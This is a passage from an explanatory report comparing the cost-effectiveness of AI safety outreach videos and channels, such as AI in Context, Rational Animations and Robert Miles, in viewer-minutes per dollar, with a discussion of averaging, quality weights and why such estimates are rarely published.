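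Circulation is a poor measure of how many people read an article, because people who buy a newspaper don't read everything in it. Otto also said his figures might be too high. If one buyer in ten read the article, the result would be 25 minutes per dollar.

His other estimate, that the work had lastingly changed the minds of about 1.8 million people, suggests a second problem. At the 22% conversion rate he used, that would require about 8.2 million readers, who would have spent 8 to 17 million minutes reading. At 254 minutes per dollar, the whole effort would have cost only $31,000 to $66,000, which is very little for a group that had been working for four years. The cost figure may leave out some staff time, or the two estimates may cover different articles.

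In a post about some early videos based on its articles, 80,000 Hours reported that promoting the videos to new audiences cost about a hundredth as much per additional hour of engagement as promoting text. Otto's result doesn't contradict this, because newspapers already have readers, so the Observatory didn't have to pay to reach them.

One commenter applied the formula to *Writing Doom*. The 27-minute film had 507,000 views, and viewers watched a third of it on average, which gives about 4.6 million viewer-minutes. Dividing by its $20,000 prize gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, but the prize isn't the production cost. Trazzi believed Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 and that counting her time would raise the total. If the full cost was $40,000, the score would be 114. Abramovitch later added the film to his unadjusted results.

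CeSIA estimated that a view of Kurzgesagt, a German channel of animated science videos, cost a funder $0.04. It assumed that Open Philanthropy's support of roughly $2 million a year had paid for about ten videos, each with around 5 million views. That is 25 views per dollar, close to Cognitive Revolution's figure, or 125 viewer-minutes per dollar if each view lasted five minutes.

CeSIA acknowledged that it didn't know exactly what the sponsorship covered, and it defined the ten videos broadly, as on topics related to effective altruism. If only one was about AI and a donor saw no value in the other nine, that donor's cost per useful view would be $0.40. CeSIA's forecast for its own project is $0.01 per view, a quarter of the $0.04 for the sponsored videos, but the forecast is not yet a result and leaves out what the YouTubers spend on making the videos.

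### Average and marginal cost

These figures are all averages, meaning total viewing divided by total cost. A donor deciding what to do with another $100,000 needs the marginal figure, which is how much extra viewing that money would buy. Abramovitch and Chen said they would have preferred to measure this.

80,000 Hours reported costs per watch hour that work out at about 540 viewer-minutes per dollar for AI in Context's first video and 150 for its second. A donor who had used the first result to predict the second would have expected more than three times as much viewing per dollar as the second video achieved. The average for both videos, about 330, is still among the highest of any channel, but later videos may do better or worse.

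A video's viewer-minutes per dollar also depend on when they are measured. The first video had produced about 350 per dollar by September 2025 and 540 by December, even with a higher estimate of its cost. Most of a video's cost comes before its release, so the figure keeps rising as long as people watch. A ranking made at any one time will therefore favor older videos over new ones.

The gap can be even larger for a channel that has its own income. Cognitive Revolution has a high average because sponsors cover most of its costs. But if Labenz would make the same episodes without donations, a gift adds no viewing unless he uses it for something new, such as better editing or more promotion. Miles is harder to judge. He has produced a lot of viewing on little money, which might mean that more money would produce much more, or that he is limited by his own time. A donor would have to ask him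 how he would use the money.

Averages of successful channels also leave out projects that collapsed or never found an audience. A commenter noted that anyone judging AI safety videos as a whole would need to include them. If every channel in the ranking had a failed counterpart that cost as much and attracted no viewers, the average return would halve.

This affects the figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar that Mox used to promote its fellowship for new creators. That figure is close to the simple average of the ten scores, about 140, which gives Trazzi's $24,000 the same weight as Rational Animations' $4.4 million. Total viewing divided by total cost, for the seven channels whose costs are public, is only about 60 viewer-minutes per dollar, and neither average is much use for predicting how new creators will do.

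### Which rankings survive different weights

Changing the baseline for viewers or for fidelity would multiply every channel's score by the same amount, so the order would stay the same. Chen worried that comparing viewers with a random person worldwide inflated the results, and suggested a random American or a random video watcher instead. A reader of Manifund's copy of the post proposed replacing Miles's videos with Anthropic's as the standard for fidelity, arguing that a baseline shouldn't come from the top of the range. Either change would matter only when comparing the channels with something outside the ranking, such as paying people to watch.

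The corrections change the order. The corrected viewer-minutes per dollar are 144 for Miles, 160 for the TikTok clips and 22 for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Miles and the clips move to the middle, and the podcast drops to near the bottom. AI in Context, Species and Cognitive Revolution are still the top three, and Rational Animations and Doom Debates stay low.

Quality scores could completely reorder the middle of the ranking. Because three scores are multiplied together, two judges who differ by a factor of two on each can end up a factor of eight apart. Abramovitch and Trazzi differed by a factor of more than 13 on The Inside View. A channel with twice as many viewer-minutes per dollar as another is therefore not clearly better value.

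The strongest result is that AI in Context and Species got more attention for their money than Rational Animations had by September 2025. Each got about seven times as many views per dollar and about 12 times as many minutes of viewing per dollar. Rational Animations would come out ahead only for someone who valued a minute of its videos more than about 12 times as highly as a minute of theirs. Doom Debates' low ranking in 2025 is equally clear, but the show has grown too much since then for that ranking to be a good guide now.

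Miles's ranking depends almost entirely on his quality score. He is well behind the leaders on unweighted minutes per dollar, unless his unpaid time is valued at zero. But with Abramovitch's score of 12 and the corrected viewing figures, he would have about 1,700 QAVM per dollar. According to Trazzi's reading of the spreadsheet, no other channel had an audience score above 6, so AI in Context, with a fidelity score of at most 0.5, could have had no more than about 1,050. Abramovitch's weights should therefore put Miles first, provided his Computerphile appearances count. Halving his audience score could put him behind both AI in Context and Species.

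That score is based largely on the informal poll in which everyone named Miles. One commenter thought it was a very big claim that a view on one channel was worth more than ten times a view on another. Abramovitch replied that he had wanted to go higher. Either opinion would have a much better basis if someone tested a random sample of each channel's viewers on what they had understood and asked what they do for a living.

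### No second edition

Abramovitch planned to extend the method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to compare videos with research and policy work. When someone asked in April 2026 about further analyses, Chen replied that Manifund had none planned, though he hoped others would do more. Neither he nor Abramovitch seems to have published a revised ranking of the channels since.

Commenters on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), posted a week before the ranking came out, gave several reasons why such estimates are rare. Dickens said that readers would disagree widely about the inputs and that changing them would radically change the results, although he thought people should make more of these estimates anyway. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and before that at GiveWell, said that AI changes so quickly that an estimate soon goes out of date.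 Chen added that large funders can show their analyses to their own donors and gain little by publishing them.

Nanda suggested giving separate estimates for donors with different assumptions. For videos, one estimate could count viewers who had never heard of AI risk, another could count actions viewers took, and a third could give extra weight to students likely to enter the field. Trazzi's clips might do best on the first estimate and Miles's videos on the third, and donors could choose the estimate that matched their goals.
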